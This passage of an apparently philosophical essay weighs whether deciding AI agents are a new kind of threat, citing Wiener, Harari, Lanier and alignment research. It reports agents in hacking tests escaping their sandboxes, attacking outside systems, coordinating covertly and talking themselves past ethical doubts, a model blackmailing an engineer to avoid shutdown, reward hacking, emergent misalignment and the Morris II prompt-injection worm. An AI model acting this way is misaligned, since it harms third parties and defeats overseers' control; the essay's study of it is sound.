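The claim that ideas need minds is also becoming less secure. In 2024 Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi created Morris II, an email containing instructions for the AI assistants that some people use to answer their mail. In their tests, an assistant that processed the email copied the instructions into its own replies, where the next assistant could do the same. The instructions were text that a person could read and ignore, but they spread without anyone reading them. They still had to be interpreted and acted on, but a program did this instead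 of a person.

This is why selecting actions is the best candidate for a difference in kind between a technology and an idea. An idea can include a rule for action, but it cannot judge whether the rule applies to a particular case. Deterrence required Soviet officers to answer an attack, but on the night of the false alarm Petrov still had to judge whether there was one. Until recently, only people and, to some extent, animals could make such judgments. When a technology develops without anyone steering it, people still make them, and a computer worm copies itself by following a fixed rule, without judging anything. A machine that could assess a situation and choose an action would do what every dangerous idea has needed a person to do, and neither Popper's numbers nor Dawkins's memes can do anything comparable.

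## The argument that a machine which decides is a new kind of threat

Some people think that AI agents are already machines of this kind, and that they belong on the list of the world's dangers for that reason. Their argument is roughly this:

1. With earlier technologies, a person chose the harmful act or set the rule that produced it.
2. AI agents choose acts that no person chose and no person's rule specified.
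3. Nobody could have read those choices off the ideas of the agents' makers.
4. An AI agent is therefore a threat in its own right, and a new kind of threat.

The first premise is needed only to show that the threat is new, since an agent could be a threat in its own right even if it had precedents. The third premise is a reply to the objection that the makers implicitly chose the acts, because the acts followed from ideas the makers already held.

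The first premise is false as it stands. CFCs thinned the ozone layer, though nobody chose that result or wrote a rule that called for it. A defender can repair the premise by restricting it to acts that something selected. This excludes the ozone case, because chlorine atoms don't select anything. The premise then holds for earlier weapons, because whenever one carried out a selected act, a person had selected it.

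### Wiener's checkers program

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), argued for the second and third premises long before anyone had built an AI agent. In a lecture that *Science* published as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he rejected the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine unless somebody put it in. He thought it led people to assume they could always step in and change what a machine was doing.

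His main counterexample was a type of checkers program that IBM had developed. It gave numerical weights to features of a position, such as the number of pieces and their freedom to move, and played the move with the highest total. Between games, it also calculated which weights would have best fitted its past wins and losses.

Suppose such a program scores a position by counting 4 points for each piece it is ahead and 1 point for each available move it has beyond its opponent's total. Move A wins a piece but leaves the program with two fewer available moves than its opponent, so it scores 4 − 2 = 2. Move B wins nothing but leaves the program with one more available move than its opponent, so it scores 1, and the program plays A. After reviewing its record, the program lowers the value of a piece to 2 points. Now A scores 0 and B scores 1, so it plays B. The programmer chose the two features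 and the method for adjusting the weights, but not the new weight or the move, and might have considered B a blunder.

According to Wiener, after 10 to 20 hours of play, programs like this could beat the people who had written them. He granted that people may in principle be able to understand any machine they make. But understanding it may take longer than the machine takes to act, just as a driver with working brakes may react too slowly to avoid hitting a wall.

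This helps clarify the third premise. Anyone with enough paper could work out the checkers program's next move in advance, so in a sense the move follows from what the programmer wrote. But the only general way to do this is to carry out the program's own calculation, using everything it learned from past games, and the programmer's ideas about checkers don't provide a shortcut.

Wiener's most famous warning is that if people use a machine they can't interrupt in time, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want, and not "a colorful imitation of it". He imagined a bottle factory, programmed for maximum productivity, that bankrupts its owner by making bottles nobody will buy. He also thought that a learning machine might one day control the launch of nuclear weapons. It would have to train on war games, because people couldn't survive enough real nuclear wars to train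 it, and it might then win by the games' scoring rules while destroying the country it was defending.

In both cases the machine carries out a badly stated purpose exactly as given, so someone who thinks the danger lies in ideas can reasonably blame the way the purpose was stated. The checkers program is better evidence for a separate threat, because its programmer's purpose was clear and the program still chose the moves.

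### From a lost game to a lost planet

Vold and Harris (2021) make a similar argument in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?* They consider three ways AI could lead to human extinction or something comparably bad: people might lose control of it, race each other to build it, or use it as a weapon. They regard only the loss of control as new with AI, because nuclear weapons also involve races and deliberate attacks.

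The argument's first premise is that people could build an AI system with a decisive advantage over human intelligence and might then be unable to control it. The second is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that a system's intelligence is logically independent of its goals, so a very capable system could have goals that conflict with human values. The third is that almost any goal gives a system a reason to acquire resources, which people also need. It follows that people could build an AI system that threatens human existence.

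Vold and Harris borrow an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Someone asks a machine to stop the oceans from becoming more acidic, and it develops a catalyst that works quickly but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. Everyone slowly suffocates, even though the machine has no hostility toward people.

The example is also a reply to critics such as the AI researchers Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, who objected that such fears project human motives onto machines. The physicist Stephen Hawking made the same reply by comparing the machine to a dam builder who floods an anthill without hating ants.

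Vold and Harris establish only that such a system is possible, which is less than their examples suggest, and they consider the risk very unlikely to materialize. That estimate may need revising, since they wrote when AI systems were still confined to narrow tasks, but the logic would be the same. Their argument is also compatible with Nielsen's view that loss of control is a special case of dangerous power. The decision argument, however, doesn't require a decisive advantage over humanity, because a machine can choose a harmful act without being able to outwit everyone who might stop it.

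Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concentrate on the third premise. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers grow AI systems rather than craft them. Engineers understand the procedure that adjusts a model's billions of numbers, but not how the resulting numbers produce its behavior. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution. Natural selection favored ancestors who liked sweet food because sugar supplied energy, and their descendants invented sucralose, which is sweet but supplies almost none. Nobody could have predicted this from knowing what evolution had rewarded.

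The comparison with evolution partly supports the premise. Training a system toward one goal can produce a system that pursues a related but different one. But developers test and retrain their models, which evolution could not do, so their intentions should have more influence on the outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares give a good reason to think that developers can't predict a system's particular choices. Their title makes a much stronger claim, which also depends on how powerful AI systems become and whether anyone can correct them.

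Harari emphasizes the first premise most. He argues that people decide what a printing press prints and which cities an atom bomb destroys, but an AI system can make such decisions itself and may eventually decide which new AI systems to develop. He compares AI to the powerful subordinates autocrats have always feared. Generals, governors and relatives overthrew, murdered or manipulated dozens of Roman emperors, while no emperor fell to a democratic revolution.

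The comparison is apt, because a general's plot is not one of the emperor's ideas, even if the emperor appointed him. But Harari's other examples of AI decisions don't all fit as well. He mentions systems that decide whether to give someone a loan, and some of these just apply a formula that the bank's staff have approved, so a refusal comes from a human rule.

### Mines, torpedoes and elephants

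The obvious objection to the first premise is that machines have long been "choosing". A thermostat turns on the heating when a room gets cold, and a mine explodes under one person and not another. But the makers of these devices, like the builders of the Soviet retaliation system, decided the response in advance.

Other weapons are harder to classify. In the Second World War, the German navy had torpedoes that steered towards the noise of a ship's propellers. A crew that chose to fire one at a convoy had set the rule it would follow, but did not always know which ship it would steer towards, because that depended on which propellers the torpedo detected. It could also turn towards the submarine that had fired it, so crews had orders to dive or keep silent after launching one.

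If an AI agent picks one of 20 sensible next steps a hundred times, there are 20^100, or about 10^130, possible sequences, so nobody can have approved each of them. The agent also compares the steps with a goal and tries something else when one fails. The number of sequences alone does not show that the agent is deciding, because the Morris worm could also have taken an enormous number of paths but picked among its targets at random.

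No obvious line separates following a rule, as a thermostat does, from deciding, as an agent does. Wiener's checkers program was already somewhere between the two, and nobody was afraid of it. So the objection is right that the difference is one of degree. This is a problem for Harari's claim that AI is completely new, but less so for the claim that it is a separate threat, since separateness also comes in degrees.

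Animals are an even older precedent. Ancient armies used elephants to break enemy lines, but the elephants sometimes panicked and trampled men on their own side, whom no general had chosen as targets. According to the Roman historian Livy, the Carthaginian general Hasdrubal's elephant drivers carried a mallet and chisel to kill any elephant that ran wild.

A defender can reply that people trained elephants but did not make them, so AI agents may still be the first manufactured things with this ability. That is a more modest kind of novelty. The size of the risk also differs, because a company can run thousands of copies of the same agent at once.

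### The agents that left their tests

The second premise was mostly a prediction when Harari gave his 2024 interview. Since then, the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed cases in which their AI agents entered computer systems that nobody had asked them to enter.

The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face began as a test of how well several of OpenAI's models could hack. OpenAI said it prompted the models to attempt advanced attacks and ran the test without the filters that normally block such attacks. Each agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of characters. OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents from the internet, but they got into Hugging Face and parts of OpenAI's own research network.

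The agents were looking for ways to pass the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they found a way to exchange messages and began to divide up the work. Most already had the right answer but carried on because they wrongly believed that the grading software would also check how they had found it, so the intrusion did not improve their scores.

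Anthropic then searched its own records and reported what it found in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In similar exercises, Claude had to attack a fictional target to find hidden information. The instructions stated that it was in a simulation with no internet access, and they put no limits on where it could look. But someone had set up the exercise wrongly, and the connection was open. One model attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one. Another released malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems.

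Anthropic reported a fourth case in September. According to CBS News' *Another Anthropic model gained access to the open internet, company says*, an early version of one Claude model accidentally made its target unreachable and tried eight times to quit. Another mistake in the setup kept it from quitting, and it then broke into a third party's system.

The harmful acts pass the decision test if they are described narrowly. People at OpenAI decided that the agents should break into something, but nobody chose Hugging Face as the target, and OpenAI refers to dangerous actions "that no human directed". The case of the company that shared its name with the assigned target is less clear, because Anthropic had told the model to attack a company of that name, but the model still picked which company it actually attacked.

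The surprise test gives a mixed result. AI researchers have known for at least a decade that AI systems find unintended ways to score well, and OpenAI was testing its models because they might be good at hacking. But it did not expect agents with separate tasks to organize themselves. One of its teams had noticed the agents leaving messages in late May, but the people who dealt with a related security problem in July did not know how significant this was.

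The agents also pass the withdrawal test, though less convincingly than the Morris worm. Nobody at OpenAI wanted to harm Hugging Face, so there was no harmful purpose to withdraw, yet the intrusion happened. It continued for about eight days before a security alert led OpenAI to investigate. But the agents depended on OpenAI's computers, so the company could stop them by ending the tests. Morris had no similar way to stop his worm. The intrusion would also not have happened if, before the tests began, OpenAI had given up its broader purpose of testing its models' hacking ability. The agents fail the origin test, as does everything else people make.

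The European Commission, which enforces the European Union's AI Act, has so far treated the incidents as a matter of company conduct. Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) reports that officials confirmed both companies had briefed them, and that one official said the incidents showed developers needed to monitor their systems. The Act requires developers of the most advanced models to address risks including AI acting outside human control.

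In October the Commission asked both companies for more information. Unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* said that by early December it was planning formal proceedings, though a spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. The Act exempts some research, but the sources thought the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risk. A fine could reach 3 per cent of a company's yearly sales.

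### Whether deciding requires consciousness

Someone could accept all these facts and still deny that the agents decided anything. The philosopher John Searle argued in a 2014 review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* that computers have no beliefs, desires or motives. He thought that people could program robots to kill, but that it was unrealistic to fear that computers would set out to destroy us for their own reasons.

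The argument needs only a weak sense of "deciding," one that does not require consciousness. If the word means consciously making up one's mind, Searle may well be right, and nobody knows how to settle the matter. Vold and Harris explicitly do not assume that a dangerous AI system would be conscious. They use "motivations" to mean the subgoals a system will pursue to reach its final goal. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that it makes sense to attribute aims to a system if doing so helps us predict its behavior. For example, a farmer who mends a fence to keep out a fox predicts the fox's behavior from its aims, without having a theory of its inner life.

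In this sense, deciding is goal-directed behavior that responds to circumstances. Researchers can test for it by keeping a system's goal the same, changing the information it has about its situation, and checking whether it acts differently. Anthropic did this after the incidents by rerunning its models from points partway through the recorded sessions, with some of the evidence altered. The model that had attacked the real company was much less likely to go ahead when the evidence included clues that nobody had authorized the attack.

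Claude Mythos 5, the model that had released the malicious software, responded less. Making it clearer that the internet was real hardly changed what the model did, although it acknowledged more often that someone could get hurt. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A mine never responds to this kind of information and will explode even after the war is over.

Anthropic interpreted the models' behavior differently in its two accounts of the incidents. In July it found no sign that a model was "pursuing a goal of its own" and attributed the incidents mainly to mistakes in the setup. In September it concluded that the models had tended to interpret evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had been reckless about possible harm, but it still maintained that they had never deviated from the exercise. This supports the thinner sense of deciding, since people supplied the goal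 and the models selected the harmful means.

The writer Michael Chorost and the philosopher Thomas Metzinger have objected to the orthogonality thesis, arguing that a superintelligent machine would understand morality better than we do and would therefore behave well. Vold and Harris doubt that intelligence would lead a system to moral facts. The 2026 incidents bear on whether understanding morality leads to good behavior, because some systems stated the relevant moral point and went ahead anyway.

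Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that releasing the software would be "NOT okay" if the internet was real, and then persuaded itself that the internet wasn't real. In the Hugging Face case, an agent wrote that it should not do unauthorized harm to real systems. It paused, then continued when another agent posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Other agents called the hacking unethical and refused to take part. None of these systems was superintelligent, so these cases don't refute Chorost and Metzinger, but they show that an AI system can recognize that an action is wrong and still take it.

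### A tool made of other people's work

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who helped develop virtual reality, denies that there is a new decision-maker. In his 2023 essay "There Is No A.I.", he describes large AI models as a form of social collaboration, in which a program combines work that people have done. He thinks we should regard AI as a tool, not a creature, partly because people who mythologize a technology are more likely to operate it badly.

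Lanier is right about where the material comes from, but the people who supplied it did not thereby choose what the model does with it. Many of the programmers whose work OpenAI's models learned from have probably never heard of Hugging Face, and those who have did not choose to break into it. If an agent's act combines the work of a million people and none of them chose it, the decision test gives the same result as before.

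The computer scientist Joanna Bryson makes a related argument in "Robots Should Be Slaves" (2010). The title is deliberately provocative and expresses her view that robots should be property and should serve people. She argues that we are responsible for robots because we determine their goals and behavior, either directly or indirectly, by specifying how they acquire their intelligence.

The last part of that claim uses "determine" too loosely. A school specifies how its pupils acquire much of their knowledge, but it doesn't determine whom they harm twenty years later. Bryson is mainly concerned with what we should build and who should answer for it, and she may be right about both. A law could make owners pay for whatever their machines do even if the machines selected some of those actions.

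Fifty years earlier, Wiener had pointed out a difficulty with the comparison to slavery. Slaveholders wanted their slaves to be both intelligent and obedient, but he argued that no slave could be completely both. He suspected that clever Greek slaves in ancient Rome had often managed their less intelligent masters. Similarly, people who want AI tools to handle unexpected problems have to let the tools choose how to solve them.

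The political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans developed a more systematic version of Lanier's view in *Science* in 2025. They argue that large models are "cultural and social technologies" and that treating them as intelligent agents is a mistake. Like writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, these models let people use information that others have gathered. A market price, for example, condenses what many buyers and sellers know into a single number.

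This challenges the third premise because it suggests that a model's output reflects human culture even when that output surprises the model's makers. Researchers have begun to run experiments on how much of an agent's behavior comes from human writing. Even if nearly all of it does, the comparison with markets doesn't show that the danger comes from anyone's ideas, since a market can crash even when every trader wants prices to rise.

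A market consists of its traders' decisions, so it stops if they all go home, but an AI agent can keep taking steps after the person who set its task has gone to bed. The four researchers were writing mainly about models, which can be a way of consulting what other people know, as a library is. An agent also has tools and a goal, so it might search elsewhere for the answers to an exam.

### Whether people can keep it in hand

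Some critics accept that AI systems can do unexpected things but deny that this makes them a special kind of threat. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades and remained under human control. They expect companies to trust an AI system with important tasks only after it has proved reliable in minor ones. They also recommend familiar safeguards such as audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and access limited to what each system needs.

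The 2026 incidents offer a lot of support for Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Anthropic believes its cases would not have happened if the exercises had really been isolated from the internet. OpenAI had not applied the protections it gives its customers. When it later tested a model with the standard instructions and software used in its public products, the model's tendency to attack surrounding systems fell by a factor of more than a hundred in some tests. OpenAI's system for monitoring the models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face, but it was not running at the time.

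A hundredfold reduction is impressive, but the number of attacks that remain depends on how often people use the agents. Suppose, with invented figures, that protection cuts the rate at which agents attack something they shouldn't from one run in 1,000 to one in 100,000. A company that ran protected agents ten million times a day could still expect 100 such attacks a day. The real rate in ordinary use is probably far lower, since most customers do not set their agents impossible hacking tasks.

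The incidents also show some limits of the safeguards. The OpenAI agents exploited previously unknown flaws in an environment the company had tested. Anthropic found that one set of its newer monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's written reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated. Audits and cut-off switches for ordinary machines don't have this weakness, because those machines can't persuade an inspector to drop a finding.

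Results have since improved somewhat. In Anthropic's simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. Anthropic is unsure how far results from a simulation apply to the real world.

Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that ordinary precautions will be enough to control the risk, an agent can still be a threat, just as a minefield is still a threat after it has been fenced. If companies have to restrict what an agent can reach and watch what it does, in case it chooses a harmful act that none of them wants, they are already treating it as a separate source of harm.

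### Reasoning with an artificial person

The physicist David Deutsch objects from the opposite direction. He thinks that AI systems which only do what people train them to do are tools, but that a truly creative system would be a person. In his 2012 essay "Creative Blocks", he argues that such a system would create new explanations, including new ideas about what to want. He thinks that trying to program it to have only approved thoughts would be futile and wrong, and that people should treat it as they should treat one another, with education, criticism, rights and laws.

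Deutsch denies that a machine that decides would be a new kind of danger. An exceptionally creative human can also do enormous harm, and he thinks the struggle between good and evil ideas will continue whatever hardware they run on. He is an unusual supporter of the view that danger lies in ideas. He expects an artificial person to be dangerous only in the way people are, because of what it believes.

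But Deutsch's position implies that most of the decision argument is right. A person is a separate threat from the people who made them, as the fraudulent fund manager is from their parents. If a creative AI system would be a person, it would be a separate threat too, and Deutsch disagrees only that the threat would be new. He might also be too confident that reasoning would work as well with an artificial person as with humans. Humans have similar bodies, childhoods and fears, which make some arguments persuasive to nearly all of them, and laws deter them partly because they dislike prison.

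His division between tools and persons also leaves out the agents of 2026. Few people would call them persons in his sense, since they were pursuing a goal that others had set. But some of them responded to reasons, at least sometimes. A clue about authorization changed what one model did, and a single word from another agent made a second model behave worse. A system can therefore be persuadable enough to choose a harmful act but too unreliable for anyone to reason it out of one.

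## How far an AI system's conduct comes from human ideas

One premise of the argument that AI agents are a new kind of threat is that nobody could have predicted their harmful choices from their makers' ideas. Lanier and Farrell's group answer that those choices still come from human culture. Both claims can be true because they are about different people. The makers are the staff of an AI company, who have a design, a purpose and opinions about how the model should behave. The culture comes from the training text, which many millions of other people wrote, mostly for unrelated reasons. For example, the makers might never have thought of a model blackmailing an engineer, even though blackmail is a familiar plot in thrillers.

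Researchers can partly measure how much each group contributes by training the same kind of model twice, once with a certain body of ideas in the training text and once without it, and comparing how the two models behave. This is an intervention in Pearl's sense, which nobody can carry out on nuclear deterrence.

### Changing the training text

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) did this with writing about AI. The web has a great deal of such writing, including stories about murderous computers and technical papers on how AI systems might deceive people. Some researchers worry that a model told to act as an AI assistant will behave like the AI systems in that material, so that people's fears help cause the conduct they fear.

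The group trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable connection strengths in the network), which is small by current standards. It trained each model on 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text, then another 50 billion that included higher-quality material. One model got ordinary text. For another, the group filtered out documents about AI and about sinister non-human minds such as HAL 9000, roughly 9 per cent of the web text. The other two got the ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of extra documents, which showed AI systems misbehaving in one case and behaving well in the other. Other AI models wrote these extra documents as news reports, lectures, research papers and film plots.

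The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can either make it follow the goals the developers specified, or make it loyal to the model's own values and hide this from the people who check it. The extra documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, so a model might have done well on these by learning something close to the answers. The researchers produced no documents for the other 1,503 questions, which came from AI safety textbooks. The table gives the share of misaligned choices.

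| Training text | Questions covered by the extra documents | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good stories had a large effect that carried over to situations they didn't cover, while the bad stories had a small effect that didn't carry over. The difference between the top two rows is the most direct evidence of the influence of human writing, because AI models wrote the added stories. Removing what people had written about AI lowered the rate by 14 points on one set of questions and 18 on the other.

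These figures are less dramatic than they look, because a model that picked between two options at random would score 50 per cent. On average, the model trained on ordinary text leaned only slightly toward good conduct, and the bad stories removed that leaning. It would be wrong to say that either model was generally inclined to misbehave, though the average could hide strong leanings in opposite directions on different questions. Guessing can't explain a score of 9 per cent, so the experiment shows that stories can give a small model a firm preference for the aligned answer. It is weaker evidence that the web's gloomy writing about AI gives models a preference for the misaligned one.

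Choosing an answer is also very different from carrying out a plan. The questions measured what each model predicted an AI assistant would do, and the models were too weak to use tools or work through long tasks. The group had the budget for only one training run for each kind of text, so it could not measure how much the results vary by chance.

There is no single share of the misconduct that is due to human writing about AI, because the influence of one body of ideas depends on which others are present. Filtering out that writing made a difference of 14 points when the training text had no added good stories, but little further difference when it did. Similarly, the effect of the drug in Pearl's example depends on aspirin.

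All four models then had the same further training in conversation, which included examples of safe behavior. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with ordinary text still made the misaligned choice 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the one with good stories. The model with bad stories did better than the one with ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early examples of bad conduct may make such conduct easier for later training to target. But when they added the bad stories only towards the end of the initial training, some of the harm lasted. Someone who writes a story about a robot uprising might thus influence a model's conduct for better or worse, depending on when the model trains on it, without having intended either outcome.

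### Insecure code and praise for dictators

The good stories didn't protect the models against a problem that Jan Betley and colleagues had reported in 2025. Betley's group fine-tuned finished models, which means training them further, on a small set of 6,000 examples. In each one, a user asked for help with a program and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning it. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, recounts that these models then praised dictators and recommended crimes in reply to questions that had nothing to do with code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

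The rate of misaligned answers depends on the questions and the model. Betley's group found a rate of 20 per cent on eight selected questions and 6 per cent on 48 questions it had fixed in advance. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) gives a rate of roughly 20 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4o and about 50 per cent for the more recent GPT-4.1.

*Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes two further comparisons by Betley's group. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not become broadly misaligned. Neither did models fine-tuned on the same insecure code when the only change was that the user had asked for it as teaching material for a computer security class.

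One explanation is that the model treats the examples as evidence about the kind of character it is supposed to be. Someone who secretly puts a security hole in a beginner's program is probably untrustworthy in other ways, but a teacher who writes the same lines for a class is not. If this is right, the link between faulty code and dictators depends on an old human idea, that people's vices tend to go together. The rival explanation is that the change is a side effect of fine-tuning, which alters numbers in the network used for the coding task, some of which also affect unrelated behavior.

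Nadaf tested these explanations on a 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. He ran identical answers through it twice, once after describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once as cautious, and recorded how the model's internal activity differed. Blocking that pattern during harmful fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to none. Adding it to the original model, which had had no harmful fine-tuning, raised them to as much as 45.4 per cent. The model apparently had a general representation of a reckless speaker before anyone trained it on bad advice, which favors the explanation from character.

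Blocking the pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow behavior in the training examples, so this may have prevented more learning than Nadaf intended. Alibaba had also already trained the model to act as an assistant, so the experiment can't show whether the representation came from the writing of millions of people or from the company's training.

The comparison with teaching material is also less secure than usually presented. When Nadaf repeated it, models fine-tuned on plain insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, and those fine-tuned on the classroom version did so 4.5 to 8 per cent. The effect is weak in a model of that size, so this may only mean that the stated reason matters more in larger models. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned on the classroom version still write insecure code about as often as the others,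 and that they give a few broadly misaligned answers if the prompt mentions teaching a cybersecurity class. The harmless reason seems to tie the misconduct to a particular situation without removing it entirely.

According to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), fine-tuning on wrong answers about health, law, personal finance or car maintenance produced broad misconduct, and more of it than fine-tuning on insecure code did. Subtly wrong answers produced slightly more misconduct than obviously wrong ones.

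Human ideas about character may explain all of this in hindsight, but they would have been little help in predicting it. None of the 6,000 examples mentioned dictators, so a company that fine-tuned a model on its own careless code would have no reason to expect the model to bring them up. Testing might not reveal the problem either. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes an attempt to repair such models with up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. Misconduct became much rarer in the standard tests but still appeared occasionally when a prompt resembled the original insecure code, so developers could wrongly believe they had fixed the model.

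### Permission to cheat

Betley's group deliberately chose bad examples to study their effects. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a similar result from training that more closely resembled ordinary product development. The automatic checks that developers use to reward working code sometimes have loopholes, so a model can collect the reward by tricking the checks instead of solving the problem. Wiener would have recognised the difficulty, since the reward is an imitation of what the developers want.

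The model in the Anthropic study learned to cheat in this way, then began to misbehave in ways no one had rewarded. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) notes that standard safety training afterwards made the model behave well in conversation, but it continued to misbehave on tasks where it acted as an agent.

MacDiarmid's group then told the model during training that the shortcut was permitted. It kept cheating, but this led to much less misconduct of other kinds. In another version, the researchers trained the model on documents that distinguished this kind of cheating from bad character in general, and *Alignment midtraining for animals* reports that the broader misconduct disappeared. People make the same distinction when they don't consider a friend dishonest for bluffing at poker.

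This is some of the best evidence for Lanier's side. The researchers kept rewarding the same behavior and changed only the idea attached to it, and the model then behaved differently in other situations. The harm came from a respectable idea, the common view that cheating is wrong and cheaters can't be trusted. People who expressed that view weren't trying to make models behave worse, but a model that absorbed it and then cheated had, in effect, learned that it was untrustworthy.

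The developers had not intended it either. They wanted working code but mistakenly left a loophole in a checking program. Tracing the broader misconduct to their ideas would mean counting an oversight as an idea, an argument that failed for the lithium at Bikini. Once they understood the problem, however, they corrected much of it with a few words of permission.

### Characters on the web

Several of these results fit a theory that *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) calls the persona selection model. In pre-training, a model learns to simulate the many characters in its training text, such as doctors, swindlers, patient teachers and film villains. Developers then train it further to bring out and refine one of them, the assistant. On this account, developers choose among characters that came from human writing. The theory doesn't predict how coherent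 the chosen character will be, or whether that character accounts for everything the model does.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for villainous personas inside language models. They used a tool that divides a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable kind of content. Across four openly available models, fine-tuning on subtly harmful advice strengthened features for sarcasm, manipulation and attempts to talk an assistant out of its rules, and weakened features for refusal and empathy. Turning up a single feature in a well-behaved version of Google's Gemma 3 produced misaligned answers 62 per cent of the time, while harmful fine-tuning produced them at most 35 per cent of the time in any of the four models.

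The researchers then searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the harmful features. These often included stories about villains, domination and harmful power. Fine-tuning models on these documents, which seemed to be the source of the features, did not reliably make the models misaligned. But fine-tuning did change their behavior after an AI model rewrote the same content as questions and answers.

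So human writing that shares its subject matter with machine misconduct is not enough to produce that misconduct. The question-and-answer form, or something about how AI models phrase things, seems to matter. Vetter and colleagues note that AI models had generated every dataset then known to cause emergent misalignment. However, the developers of these four models have not published their training text, so the million documents were a stand-in for it. A short round of fine-tuning on villain stories may also have less effect than including them throughout pre-training. The stories could still be necessary but not scarce, as fission physics was for the bomb.

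### What the makers can add

Anthropic reported in 2025 that AI models from several companies sometimes did shocking things when researchers put them in fictional dilemmas. In the best-known case, a model blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to find out why in *Teaching Claude Why*.

The researchers considered three explanations for the misbehavior. Anthropic's safety training might have accidentally rewarded it, another part of the training might have encouraged it, or the safety training might have left a gap, so that the model fell back on what it had learned from its original training text. They came to favor the third explanation. Nearly all of the safety training at the time consisted of conversations, whereas in the dilemmas the model had tools and a job to do. They think Claude took the prompt for the opening of a dramatic story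 and behaved as AI systems do in such stories, an expectation it most likely got from science fiction. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Anthropic had trained the character Claude, and the other names seemed to evoke a different character.

On this account, the blackmail came from human ideas. The makers' own ideas opposed it, but their influence on the system didn't extend far enough to prevent it. The conflict between the two groups is clearer here than in the other experiments. It also suggested adding more of the makers' ideas to the training material as a remedy.

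The researchers first tried the obvious method. They generated about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resisted similar temptations, but training on these reduced misconduct only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the examples also explained its decision in terms of its values, misconduct fell to about 3 per cent. In another set, users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas and Claude gave thoughtful answers, without facing any temptation itself. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations worked as well as training on about 85 million tokens of examples that closely resembled the test.

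Anthropic has written what it calls a constitution, a statement of how Claude should behave and why. In one experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI characters also cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The results depended a lot on the quality of the writing. In the advice examples, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely, and leaving out that step raised misconduct from about 1 per cent to 19 per cent.

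These results count against any version of the decision argument in which the makers supply only the machinery and the conduct comes from elsewhere. Makers can write down their reasons, and those reasons influence what the model does in situations nobody described to it. If makers do this enough, more of a model's choices may well express ideas its makers hold.

It is unclear how much of an AI system's conduct comes from human ideas. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why some of their methods work. They also found that models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think, which suggests that the Claude character doesn't fully determine how the model behaves. Anthropic had used these methods on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, presumably including Mythos 5, which later released malicious software in one of the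 2026 incidents.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) is more pessimistic. Jack Lindsey, who studies the inner workings of models at Anthropic, wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions AI systems trying to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. This is consistent with the successes in *Teaching Claude Why*, because a few methods carried over to unfamiliar situations while others, including the most obvious one, mostly did not. Both kinds can look equally good on a test that resembles the training examples, so developers can't always tell them apart.

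### A preference hidden in numbers

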